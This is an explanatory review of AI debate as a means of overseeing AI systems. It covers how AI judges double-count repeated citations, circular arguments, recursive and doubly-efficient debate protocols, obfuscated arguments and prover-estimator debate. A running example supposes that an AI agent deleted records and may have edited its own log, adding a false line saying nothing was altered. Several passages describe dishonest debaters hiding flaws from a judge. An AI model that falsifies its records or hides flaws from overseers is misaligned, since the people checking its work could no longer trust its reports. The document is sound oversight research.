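Shao and colleagues told their models to use only the earliest report from each source. They measured error as the average squared distance between each model's answer and the correct probability. Haiku's error fell from 0.031 to 0.001 when the later reports were fully dependent on the source, but rose from 0.014 to 0.043 when reports from the same source erred independently. Opus and Sol, which had hardly any error to correct, followed the instruction exactly and did worse except where the later reports added nothing. A milder instruction, that copies add nothing but different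 reports from one source may add something, did almost no harm but corrected much less of Haiku's double counting.

Removing the copies before the judge saw them was the most effective remedy for weaker judges. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles, grouped the copies with software, and showed the judge only the earliest report in each group. When phi4 had reworded the copies, this cut its acceptance of false claims from 67% to 14%, and Llama's from 62% to 9%. But phi4 also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, and Llama 10 points fewer, since repetition had been persuading Llama of true claims as well.

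Copies were hard to recognise. Software that compared wording missed every reworded copy, so the researchers also compared the names, dates and figures in each pair of articles. This comparison caught most rewrites by language models but only 17% of the articles that human journalists had based on a shared source. It could not help against sources that agreed on the same lie without copying each other. A debate over a numbered log avoids much of this difficulty, because software can group citations by line number instead of guessing from the wording.

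None of these four experiments included debaters. In a debate, Bob can point out that Alice's citations of lines 640 and 900 rest on the same comparison, and the judge can check this by reading both lines. Enke and Zimmermann's results suggest that people would respond well to such a reminder, but the results with notes and tables suggest that some AI judges would ignore it or overreact.

Developers can test an AI judge by giving it the same debate with and without the repeated citations, keeping any new arguments in both versions so that only the number of citations changes. For row 57, a judge that starts from even odds should not become more than 80% confident, however often Alice cites line 640.

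## When an argument from shared evidence begs the question

Double counting gives a piece of evidence too much weight. When Alice cites line 640 three times, her first citation is still evidence, and a judge can correct the error by counting the line once. An argument that begs the question gives a doubter no support even the first time, because the doubter would have to accept the disputed claim before accepting the premise. Software that merges repeated citations therefore can't fix such an argument.

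### Two kinds of circle

Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, starts from the purpose of an argument, which is meant to offer premises that give someone who doubts a claim a reason to accept it. "A, therefore A" is logically valid, since the conclusion cannot be false if the premise is true. But it fails in its purpose, because nobody who doubts A will accept A as a premise.

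Walton describes two ways an argument can beg the question. In equivalency circularity, the premise repeats the conclusion, usually in other words. A textbook example is the argument that unlimited freedom of speech is good for the state because the community benefits when everyone is free to express their opinions. In dependency circularity, the premise is a different statement, but someone who doubts the conclusion can arrive at the premise only by first accepting the conclusion.

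Philosophers disagree about what this dependence consists of. *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola, 2009) compares an objective account with a subjective one. On the objective account, an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe the premise without first being justified in believing the conclusion. On the subjective account, which Sinnott-Armstrong (1999) developed in *Begging the question*, an argument begs the question if a particular person's belief in the premise depends on their belief in the conclusion, or on their reason for believing the conclusion.

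Ritola illustrates the difference with the argument that Jones has never married, so he is a bachelor. Someone who learned from municipal records that Jones never married has a good reason to conclude that he is a bachelor. Someone else might have guessed from Jones's appearance that he was a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, and then forgotten the guess. This person would be arguing in a circle if they made the same argument.

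Suppose Alice says that the deleted records have the same addresses as the earlier ones. She may have read the addresses, or she may have assumed that they match because she believes the records belong to the same people. The judge cannot see how she formed the belief but can look up the addresses. If they match, the judge has a reason that does not depend on the disputed claim, even if Alice had none. The verdict therefore depends more on how the judge can establish a premise than on how the debater came to believe it.

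An argument can also beg the question for one listener but not another. *Pathological Circularity* suggests that all good arguments are circular in a weak sense, and that the fault lies in relying on an assumption the audience cannot accept without further argument. Hazlett (2006), in *Epistemic conceptions of begging the question*, agrees with several other philosophers that a person can reason properly even if they could not present that reasoning to someone else without begging the question. For instance, the judge may have good reason to trust the log but be unable to give Bob a reason he would accept.

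### Three disputes about one log

Suppose Alice and Bob both accept the log as an accurate record. Bob argues that the deletion removed real people and cites rows 418 and 1,903. He cites them five times in all, whatever Alice answers. The judge can see that the given names differ without deciding whether the deletion was right. So Bob's argument is not circular, though it may be weak, since two rows out of 212 do not prove much.

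Now suppose Bob suspects that the agent edited the log before handing it over. Alice points to the last line, which reads "log complete, no entries altered". An agent that had edited the log could have written this line too, so the judge has no reason to believe it unless they already trust the log. Ritola describes a loan applicant who argues the same way. The applicant names Mrs Smith as a reference, and when the bank manager asks how to tell whether Mrs Smith is trustworthy, the applicant assures the manager that she is.

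Walton (1991) treats begging the question as a tactic for evading the burden of proof. Alice must give the judge a reason to trust the log, and she can appear to have done so by quoting the log itself. The judge should ask her for evidence from a source the agent could not have edited, such as the data centre's own record of the commands the agent ran.

Finally, suppose Bob accepts the whole log as genuine but disputes what the agent meant by its comment "duplicates removed". Alice says the agent meant second records of the same person. Bob says it meant any record that matched an earlier one on surname and year of birth. Alice quotes the comment again to support her reading. Bob already accepts that the agent wrote it, and the quotation supports her reading only if "duplicates" means what she says it means, so her argument begs the question.

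The judge could make progress by reading the command itself, which selected records by surname and year of birth, or by checking how the agent used the word elsewhere. Alice could quote the comment again without arguing in a circle if she put it next to an earlier line where the agent defined its terms. Even if she then won the point, she would have shown only what the agent believed about the records, not that the belief was true.

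An argument isn't circular just because it uses shared evidence or repeats it, as Bob's five citations of the same two rows show. Alice's appeal to the last line would fail just as badly if she had cited it only once and Bob had never seen the log.

Sharing evidence can make circular reasoning harder to notice, though. A judge who hears both debaters quote the log may assume that both trust all of it, when Bob relies on two rows and doubts the last line. His position is consistent, because an agent editing the log to hide its mistakes would be very unlikely to add two rows that reveal one.

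### Using a source to prove its own reliability

Alice's appeal to the last line is easy to see through. Jonathan Vogel described a less obvious case in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). A driver trusts her petrol gauge without ever having checked it. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full. She can also see the reading, so she concludes that the gauge was right that time. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Each step looks reasonable, but she has never looked in the tank, and a gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same perfect record.

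Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The judge could bootstrap by reading the automatic comparison's result in the log for each of the 212 deleted records, accepting it, and noting that the comparison was right. The comparison would then have a record of 212 correct results out of 212.

Stewart Cohen, in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), argued that this is a problem for any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. If the driver can know from the gauge alone that her tank is full, it is hard to explain why she cannot then learn that the gauge works. But if she must first establish that the gauge works, she needs another source, and must then establish that this one works too.

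In practice, the judge can often find a suitable test. The judge could check the comparison by running it on pairs of records from people whose identities are already known. This test assumes those identities are correct, but Alice and Bob don't dispute them.

Crispin Wright explains the fault in bootstrapping as a failure of transmission, an idea he developed in *Cogency and Question-Begging* (2000) and later papers. In one example, an onlooker sees Jones mark a cross on a ballot paper, concludes that Jones has voted, and infers from this that an election is taking place. The last step is valid, since nobody can vote without an election. But the cross is evidence of a vote only for someone who already has reason to think that this is an election and not a rehearsal of one. The argument therefore gives the onlooker no new reason to believe in the election, even if every statement in it is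 true and well supported. Ebert's *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge* proposes a similar general criterion, by which an argument begs the question if it could not possibly add to the knowledge of an imagined reasoner called a "Never-failing Minimally Competent Knower".

Adding a track record does not help if the record comes from the same source. Ritola imagines two philosophers considering the argument that God exists because they clearly perceive that he does. They know that they live either in God's world, where their faculties work, or in a demon's world, where their faculties do not. They recall that their clear perceptions have been right in the past, but realise that they are relying on memory, which a demon could also have corrupted. Neither philosopher believes in God yet, so neither bases a premise on that belief. Ritola takes this as a reason to keep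 the objective account of question-begging alongside the subjective one. Similarly, Alice cannot show that the log is reliable by citing entries in which the agent recorded that its earlier entries were correct.

### When a circle can raise confidence

Using a source to assess itself is sometimes legitimate. Tomoji Shogenji argued in *Self-Dependent Justification Without Circularity* (2000) that we can use evidence from a source to confirm its reliability without assuming that reliability beforehand. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford made a related case in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007). They held that an argument's strength depends on the probabilities involved as well as its form, so some arguments that look circular can rationally raise confidence in their conclusions.

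Suppose the log contains 20 totals that the judge can recalculate from other lines. The chance that they all agree is 90% if the log is unaltered and 30% if it has been altered, because someone who changes an entry may forget to update the totals. If they all agree, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a judge who started at even odds should be 75% confident that the log is unaltered. This check is evidence even though the judge used nothing outside the log, because the totals could have disagreed.

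The driver's check of her gauge could not have failed. She judged how full the tank was by reading the gauge, so her estimate was bound to match the reading whether or not the gauge worked, and the likelihood ratio was 1. The last line of the log could even be evidence against the log. If 60% of honest logs and 90% of altered logs end with a statement that nobody has altered them, the likelihood ratio is two thirds, and the judge's confidence in the log should fall from 50% to 40%.

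A claim and a source can also support each other. Suppose the judge thinks the automatic comparison is equally likely to be working or broken. A working comparison is always right, and a broken one gives "same person" half the time regardless of the truth. For the deleted record in row 1,204, the result is "same person". The judge already thought this record was 80% likely to be a duplicate, because the addresses match.

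A working comparison had an 80% chance of giving this result, and a broken one had a 50% chance. The probability that the comparison works therefore rises to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62%

The probability that the record is a duplicate rises to 92%, and the judge's confidence in the comparison rises too. Both increases follow from a single calculation, so the reasoning is not circular, even though the judge may seem to be using the result and the comparison to justify each other. The table shows the results for other starting probabilities.

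| Chance of a duplicate before the result | Chance of a duplicate after it | Chance that the comparison works, before | Chance that it works, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 50% | 62% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 43% | 50% | 29% |

The judge's trust in the comparison rises only because of the matching addresses, which are separate evidence that the record is a duplicate. A judge without such evidence learns nothing about the comparison from its result. A judge who doubts that the record is a duplicate should trust the comparison less after seeing the result, so Alice cannot use this argument to defend the comparison to someone who shares Bob's doubts.

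The judge can also count the comparison's result only once. The new figure of 92% already includes that result, so checking that figure against the result again would raise trust in the comparison from 62% to 75% without any new evidence.

The calculation also depends on figures the debaters may dispute. If Bob thinks an agent clever enough to alter the log would have corrected all the totals, he will put the chance that the totals agree in an altered log near 90%, and their agreement is then no evidence either way. Alice would need separate evidence about how such agents behave.

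Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen offers another defence of question-begging arguments. He claims that they can give someone a reasonable belief if that person has independent reasons for the premises but does not rely on those reasons. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) disputes this. In Alice and Bob's case, the judge might have the data centre's record, which shows that the log is intact, but instead trust the log because of its last line. The judge would be right and would have good evidence, but the last line would add nothing to that evidence.

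### Rejecting a debater because "the evidence shows" otherwise

Judges can argue in a circle about the debaters too. Suppose the judge reads the log and decides that the deletion was sound. Bob has read the same log and thinks it was not. The judge reasons that since the log shows the deletion was sound, Bob must have been careless, and his opinion should be given no weight.

David Christensen argues against this kind of reasoning in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011). His Independence principle is that when people decide how much weight to give someone's disagreement, they should set aside the reasoning behind their own view of the disputed question. In his best-known example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither may say, "The answer is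 $43, so you have made a mistake." But one may point out that the other has drunk more wine, because that reason for doubt does not depend on either calculation.

The judge could use track records in the same way. Suppose the judge has been right in 80% of similar cases and Bob in 60%, and their errors are independent. Since they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The odds in the judge's favour are 0.8 × 0.4 to 0.2 × 0.6, or 8 to 3, which is a 73% chance. This calculation does not depend on how convincing the judge found the log.

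In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly argues that the original evidence still counts after two people discover that they disagree, and so should not be left out. If one friend added up the bill correctly, the figures on it support that friend's answer, and the other friend's mistake doesn't change that. By the same argument, a judge who has read the log correctly may be entitled to more than 73% confidence, but the log gives no such support to a judge who has misread it, however strong that judge's impression.

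The difficulty is that both judges would say the evidence shows they are right. The judge who counted Margaret and Peggy as two different people would have told Alice so. Christensen would fault this judge for using the misreading to dismiss her objection, and Kelly would fault the misreading itself. Christensen's principle is easier to act on, because a judge can follow it without knowing who has read the evidence correctly. But Kelly's argument brings out a drawback. A judge who sets aside a correct reading whenever someone disagrees loses good evidence, and a debater can make this happen at any time by disagreeing.

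This drawback is smaller in debate. If Bob can win only by opposing Alice, he would object to any analysis, so the judge doesn't need the log to ignore the mere fact that he disagrees. The judge must still consider his arguments, which may be correct even though he has a motive to object.

The principle matters more for Bob's testimony, such as his claim about the 140 different people. A judge who has not counted them may doubt the figure because of Bob's incentives or record, but should not dismiss it on the grounds that the deletion was sound.

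A dispute about standards is harder to handle. Bob might refuse to accept any log as evidence about the agent that wrote it. In *Empathy, Open-Mindedness and Virtue in Argumentation*, Caravello (2018) opposes the widely held view that people may rely on basic norms even when they know the other side rejects them. But a judge could not drop every norm that a debater rejects, because Bob could then defeat any argument by refusing to accept its premises. As a workable compromise, the judge could ask Bob for a reason to doubt the log and let Alice dispute that reason.

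### Circular arguments in a recursive debate

Debate seems to need arguments that branch downwards until they reach premises a person can check, but a recursive debate has a limited number of steps. In a discussion of his post *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Abram Demski told Paul Christiano he worried that clever debaters could argue in a circle too large for a debate to expose, or build a chain of argument so long that its flaw lay too deep to reach.

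Bob can easily expose a small circular argument. If Alice defends the log by appealing to the agent's summary, the summary by appealing to a backup file, and the backup file by appealing to the log, he can quote her first claim back to her. Debate has an advantage here over iterated amplification, in which separate copies of a model answer the subquestions. A copy that sees only its own subquestion could unknowingly ask the original question again. But if Alice's circle contains a thousand claims and the debate allows ten steps, Bob can't reach the claim that repeats.

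Christiano replied that the judge does not need to find the repetition. When no steps remain and a debater says "X because Y and Z", the judge should accept this only if Y, Z and the inference from them are self-evident. Otherwise, "I don't know but I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X". A debater arguing in a circle cannot finish on a self-evident claim, so the judge remains very unsure at the bottom of the argument, and Christiano says "all that uncertainty is going to propagate all the way up."

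Suppose each of Alice's claims is 90% likely if the claim below it is true and 10% likely if it is false. A judge who is 60% confident in the lowest claim should be 58% confident in the next one up, then 56%, and only 51% after ten steps. A longer circle would therefore not help Alice.

This answer works only if the judge knows when to be unsure. If the links are much stronger, at 99% and 1%, a judge who is wrongly 95% confident in the lowest claim will still be 87% confident ten steps up. A judge could quite possibly make this mistake if the lowest claim sounds like common sense.

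Christiano's rule also cannot distinguish a circular argument from a sound one that needs more steps than the debate allows, because the judge should be unsure of both. The rule stops a circular argument from winning outright, but it does not show the judge which answer is right. Christiano reported that when one debater's arguments were simple enough to settle in the steps available and the other's were not, the more helpful debater usually won. This favours honest debaters only when they can defend the truth within those steps.

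#### Judging each claim on its merits

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski later proposed a version of debate that does not need arguments to branch all the way down to checkable premises. It does not rely on factored cognition, the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into smaller ones. The judge assesses each claim on its merits, without assuming that the debater could defend it in further steps. Demski assumes instead that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it that a person can understand, and that every bad defeater has a defeater too.

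The post does not discuss circular arguments, but its proposal applies to them. When Alice cites the last line of the log, Bob can explain that an agent that had altered the log could have written that line. His objection takes one sentence, and the judge can assess it without following the argument further. A circle of a thousand claims is harder because it may have no defeater short enough for a person to follow.

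The scoring is meant to discourage Alice from replying with another bad argument. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive defeater and loses two if the opponent then defeats it. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and that Bob refutes every bad argument if he gets another turn. If the penalty were only one point, Alice would gain one point from a bad reply and lose 0.9 on average, so she would keep replying in the hope that the debate ended before Bob's next turn. With a two-point penalty, she would lose 1.8 on average, so she does better to concede.

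Demski partly withdrew this argument after Rohin Shah commented on the post. If Alice can always find another reply that convinces the judge, the judge cannot tell an honest debate from a dishonest one, whatever the scoring. Shah suggested assuming that convincing dishonest replies sometimes run out. Demski preferred the weaker assumption that such replies are harder to find during training. He also conceded that the post gave little reason to prefer the new scoring.

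In theory, the proposal also covers fewer problems than the original debate game, which lets a limited judge settle any problem in PSPACE with perfect play. Demski's argument covers only NP, the problems where a quick calculation can confirm a "yes" from a short proof. The judge has to be able to check the whole case for an answer, and the remaining turns are for correcting the judge's mistakes. In Alice and Bob's debate, the judge could check an argument about two rows of the log but perhaps not one about every decision in the agent's 12 hours of work.

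### Setting the disputed claim aside

A judge can test for circularity without settling these philosophical disagreements. The judge writes down the disputed claim and treats it as undecided, not as false. The judge then strikes out every premise that only someone who already believed the claim would accept, and checks what support remains.

If the two sides dispute the deletion but both trust the log, Bob's two rows count fully as evidence. If they dispute whether the agent altered the log, the last line begs the question, but the 20 recalculated totals still count. If they dispute the meaning of "duplicates", the repeated quotation begs the question, but the command still counts and favours Bob's reading.

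The test can rule out only part of an argument. Walton (2005), in *Begging the Question in Arguments Based on Testimony*, describes a group in which a, b and c vouch for d, while b, d and e vouch for a. Since a and d vouch for each other, the reasoning is circular. But a judge deciding whether to trust d can discard a's recommendation to the extent that it rests on d's, and still have those of b and c. The same would apply to AI models that vouch for one another's work, provided some of the recommendations come from outside the circle.

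A judge who is unsure whether to strike out a premise can ask the debater for evidence of it. A teaching page from Lander University recommends this because people who argue in a circle then find it hard not to repeat their conclusion. An AI debater may be better at rewording it, so the judge should compare the answer with the disputed claim, not just check that it sounds different.

The judge should also state the disputed claim narrowly. If the judge excluded the whole log because Bob doubts it, that would also exclude Bob's own two rows, and neither side would have much evidence left. "The agent altered the entries about the deletion" is a better statement of his doubt than "the log is unreliable", because it leaves the rest of the log available as evidence.

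The same test applies to the judge's opinion of Bob. Before dismissing him as careless, the judge should leave open whether the deletion was sound and look for other signs of carelessness, such as row numbers he cited wrongly.

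## The judge's own check as the end point of the recursion

Alice and Bob's disagreement narrowed from twelve hours of work to two pairs of given names. Each round covered only the claim Bob had contested in the previous round, until one leaf claim was left for the judge.

The judge therefore decides very little directly, but the whole verdict depends on what it does decide. If the judge misreads row 418, no later stage corrects the mistake.

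### What a short check can settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how much a judge gains from debate. Their judge can do only quick calculations. Suppose someone asks whether 200 wedding guests can be seated so that nobody sits next to an enemy. The judge might search for years without finding a plan, but if a debater produces one, the judge can check it table by table. Problems like this, whose solutions can be checked quickly, form the class NP.

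Other questions need an exchange between the debaters. To show that White can force checkmate in two moves, Alice names White's first move, Bob names Black's best reply, and Alice names the move that gives checkmate. The judge must know the rules of chess but doesn't have to play well. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that each further exchange lets the judge decide a harder class of problems. If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

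This comparison assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge gets the last check right. A judge who thinks the king is checkmated when it can still escape will reward the wrong debater, however well both played.

### Rules for judging the last claim

Few debates end in a result as clear as a checkmate, so the judge needs a rule for claims that neither side has had time to defend. Paul Christiano proposed one in reply to Abram Demski's post on judging debates. When no steps remain, the judge gives a best guess based on what the debaters have said. When steps remain and neither debater challenges anything, the judge assumes that both could have defended all their statements in the remaining steps. If the debaters disagree about a smaller claim, the judge ignores the original question and decides the debate on that claim.

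Christiano accepts that the assumption about unchallenged statements is false early in training. Even later, the judge knows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He says that how much a judge can infer from this is an open research question.

Vanessa Kosoy suggested a simpler rule, that judges should state their honest opinion. Demski's post had already objected to it, using the example of a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. An honest debater says that a long list adds up to 91, because the first half adds up to 50 and the second half to 41. An opponent who disagrees must say which half is wrong, then which half of that half, and so on. With 1,024 numbers, nine such steps lead to a single addition that the judge can check.

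This would not satisfy an honest judge, because the one checked addition shows almost nothing about the total and everything else is the debaters' word. A judge who distrusts the debaters cannot decide, and one who trusts them will side with whoever answers first, since the first debater can choose the right answer and leave the opponent with a wrong one. In Demski's parody, the first debater announces that the total is 92, refuses to split the list because that would only give the opponent something to attack, and wins.

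Kosoy had in mind yes-or-no questions with each debater assigned a side, and Demski agreed that this greatly reduces the problem. But under Kosoy's rule, the judge has to be able to follow the whole argument for an answer. Debaters could still help by finding arguments faster than people can, but if an argument were too large for the judge to follow, they could not establish its conclusion by having the judge check one small claim.

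Barnes and colleagues used a more detailed rule in their experiments at OpenAI. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, and the other raises objections. The debater who made the claims concedes or challenges each objection. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. When the rounds run out or nobody challenges an objection, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it.

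Alice might claim that the command deleted only duplicates, and Bob might object that rows 418 and 1,903 name different people from the records they matched. The judge only has to decide whether a reader would be better informed with Bob's objection than without it, not whether the deletion was sound. If rounds remain, the judge also assumes that any objection a debater conceded would probably have succeeded, and that nobody missed an obvious one.

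Under Christiano's rule and the OpenAI rule, the judge treats an unchallenged claim as testimony that the opponent could have contradicted, but under Kosoy's rule the judge gives such a claim only the weight they think it deserves.

All three rules also assume that people can judge a small claim well. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments from 2020 in which Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

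### Doubly-efficient debate, step by step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents a protocol that allows for such variation. It treats a task as a list of written instructions, some of which call for human judgement. For example, a researcher reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn might be instructed to leave out any study with a clear flaw. At each such step, the human-judgement oracle gives the answer of a randomly chosen person. The correct result is the one the instructions would usually produce if real people answered at every such step, which would be far too expensive to do.

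If people always agreed, a simple protocol would work. Alice would write out every step, Bob would point to one he thought was wrong, and a person would check that step. Because people disagree, Alice gives probabilities instead:

1. Alice states how likely a person is to answer yes at this step, given the steps before it. She might say that 75% of people would call the records in row 57 duplicates.
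2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. Isolated copies of the debaters do this, so neither can react to the other's number. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part.
3. If the result is 0.75 or less, "yes" goes into the record. Otherwise "no" does. The debate then moves to the next step.
4. Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The verifier, which applies the rules of the debate, then puts that one question to a fresh sample of people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure, and Bob wins if it is not.
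5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the record is the verdict.

Neither Alice nor Bob can bias the random number as long as the other's contribution is random. Alice can cheat only by misstating a probability, and Bob can have any probability tested.

Alice and Bob can consult the same oracle as the verifier. They do this by predicting what people would say, using what they learned in training, while the verifier asks people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not assume that the debaters report their predictions honestly.

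The verifier's check is still independent of those reports. The people in the sample answer after Alice has committed to a figure, and their question is about two records rather than about Alice. Knowing the oracle well helps her state the right figure but does not help her defend a wrong one. It also lets Bob tell which step to stop at without asking anyone.

The check is independent of the debaters' influence, but it is not statistically independent of their answers. If people tend to misjudge a certain kind of record, Alice will predict the mistake, Bob will agree with her prediction, and the sample will confirm it. The check also takes the record so far as given. If an earlier step was wrong, people will answer a question that contains the error, so Bob has to stop the debate at that step.

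The protocol gives the right side at least a 60% chance of winning, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Running it 101 times and taking the majority raises this to about 98%. It is called "doubly-efficient" because both the honest debater and the verifier have only a modest amount of work to do. The honest debater needs little more effort than the task itself takes, and the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the task.

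Developers consult people only during training, and once the system is in use, they trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. The theorem also requires that people could verify the whole written record, given enough time.

### When small errors add up

Alice's probabilities are estimates, so they will be slightly off even if she is honest. Whether this matters depends on the task. Suppose the instructions ask people to judge each of the 212 deleted records and report the share that are duplicates. If every probability is off by 0.1 percentage points, the expected share is off by at most 0.1 points.

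Now suppose the instructions ask whether the number of duplicates is odd, and everyone would say that none of the records is a duplicate. The right answer is certainly no. If each record instead has a 0.1% chance of being called a duplicate, the chance of an odd number rises from zero to about 17%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number K, the Lipschitz constant. If no answer probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount:

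change in the result < K × largest change in any answer

K is about 1 for the share of duplicates. It is about 212 for the odd-or-even question because all the errors push in the same direction.

A larger K requires the verifier to measure Alice's figure more precisely, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. The number of samples therefore grows with K². The odd-or-even question would need about 45,000 times as many samples as the question about the share. The protocol takes less effort than asking people at every step only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

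The number of samples is also large, even with K equal to 1. The constants in the published protocol then allow Alice an error of about 0.17 percentage points, and the verifier needs about 20 million answers to detect anything larger. The researchers chose these constants to make a proof work, and a version they checked by computer uses different ones. A developer who only needs to measure a figure of 75% to within five points could ask about 290 people. Under the theorem, the amount of human judgement stays constant as the task grows, but it isn't necessarily small.

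### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Bob can stop a dishonest argument only if he can find the false step. In doubly-efficient debate he can find it, because the argument is short enough for him to work through. The original hope for debate was to settle questions whose full arguments are far too long for him to check this way.

*Obfuscated arguments* exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. He then knows that at least one of her claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody has a practical way of doing that for hard numbers of this size. If he checks a range at random, he will almost certainly pick one where she is right.

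The judge then checks one small claim, correctly finds it true, and rules for Alice, who is on the wrong side. Barnes and colleagues saw this danger in their own rules, which treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw. Reversing the rule wouldn't help, because Bob could then defeat any long, sound argument by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

The same could happen with the log. Alice might defend the rise in earnings with 5,000 claims about individual commands. Bob might know from other surveys that a rise of this size is implausible, but not which command produced it.

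*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each is to be true instead of having to name the false one. Alice then chooses one and argues that his figure is too high or too low, and they repeat the process with that claim.

In cryptography, two things are computationally indistinguishable if no feasible calculation can tell them apart. If Alice hides a flaw so well that neither debater can find it, neither can tell Bob's cautious probabilities from the best possible ones. She cannot show that any particular probability is wrong, so she gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

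The protocol does not help with the argument about the prime number, because one false claim in a million is enough to overturn Alice's conclusion. Probabilities of 99.9999% and 100% therefore lead to different answers. The guarantee covers only stable decompositions, in which small errors about the smaller claims do not change the answer to the larger one. Li and colleagues also point out that the protocol protects against dishonesty only on average over many questions, and that Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on Alice's.

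### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to look at. It measures this in bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Suppose a calculation consists of about a million simple operations, each combining two earlier one-bit values into a new one. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob uses 20 bits to name one he thinks is wrong. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's result for that operation, and the two values that went into it, which is 23 bits out of a transcript of more than a million. If the calculation were twice as long, the judge would need to read only one more bit.

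Their main theorem extends this to essentially everything debate can settle with an efficient judge. The number of bits the judge reads grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a small, fixed number of bits. The judge cannot do much better, because an answer that depends on every part of the question always requires at least a logarithmic number of bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read doesn't help, at least for the hardest of these problems.

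The debaters in this theory are all-powerful, so Bob always finds the error and obfuscation never arises. The theory also measures how much the judge reads but leaves out how hard it is to understand. Twenty-three bits are enough when the last question is whether a simple operation is correct, but the judge may have to think for a week if it is whether a statistical assumption is reasonable. Because the judge reads so little, misreading a single bit can reverse the verdict.

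Li and colleagues studied debaters with limited computing power who must rely on human judgement. In their protocol, Bob can respond to Alice's smaller claims by contesting one of them or by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in them. If he shows this, she loses at once.

In their example, everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption if most published papers support it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If most do not, she must have described at least a sixth of all the papers falsely, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie by checking one paper at random from her two thirds. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single false description could reverse the conclusion, and Bob can object that he might have to check all 50 to find it.

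The measure of sensitivity, which the researchers call ρ, is 4 for Alice's claim about two thirds of the papers and 50 for her claim about 50 out of 99. Each debate ends with one small question for a person, about a single leaf claim. In a debate that goes d levels deep, Bob has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of reaching a false leaf claim. With 99 claims at each level and three levels, Alice's full argument has 970,299 leaf claims. If ρ is 4, Bob has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching her in a single debate, and over 191 debates he catches her 95% of the time.

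Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only query human judgement can do substantially better on such questions. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question separately. However, the protocol excludes arguments in which every part has to be right. If Alice's conclusion needs all 212 deletions to be sound, ρ is 212, and Bob can object that she is relying on too many uncertain judgements at once.

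### Whether training finds the honest strategy

A proof that honest debaters can win doesn't show that training will produce them. Lechner and colleagues object that earlier theory mostly assumes the judge is known, whereas real debaters have to learn from their wins and losses what the judge accepts. They also think AI systems' main advantage over people is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people have not than from solving harder calculations.

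In one model of debate, the debaters argue over a series of questions and learn the judge's verdict on each, but never the right answer. They know what class of judges the judge belongs to, but not which member it is. For some classes, debaters who oppose each other never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. A debater who wants to win has no reason to make the arguments that would teach both debaters the most about the judge.

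Wrong verdicts by the judge can multiply the debaters' mistakes. In ordinary learning of this kind, 50 misleading answers cause about 50 extra mistakes, plus a smaller number that depends on the problem. Lechner and colleagues construct cases where the debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10, 50 wrong verdicts could cause several hundred mistakes. These are worst cases built for a proof, not predictions about ordinary training, but they show that a judge who is right 99% of the time need not produce debaters who are right nearly as often.

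### Letting the debaters settle it

If opposition can hinder learning, the debaters might do better to look for the point that divides them and settle it together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this without any training, using 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In standard debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux (the premise or step on which their disagreement depended), and either could adopt the other's answer. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges.

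| What determines the final answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 19.6% |
| The judge, after a standard debate | 49.2% |
| The judge, after reading each model's separate case | 57.0% |
| The judge, after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger of the two models, alone | 64.6% |

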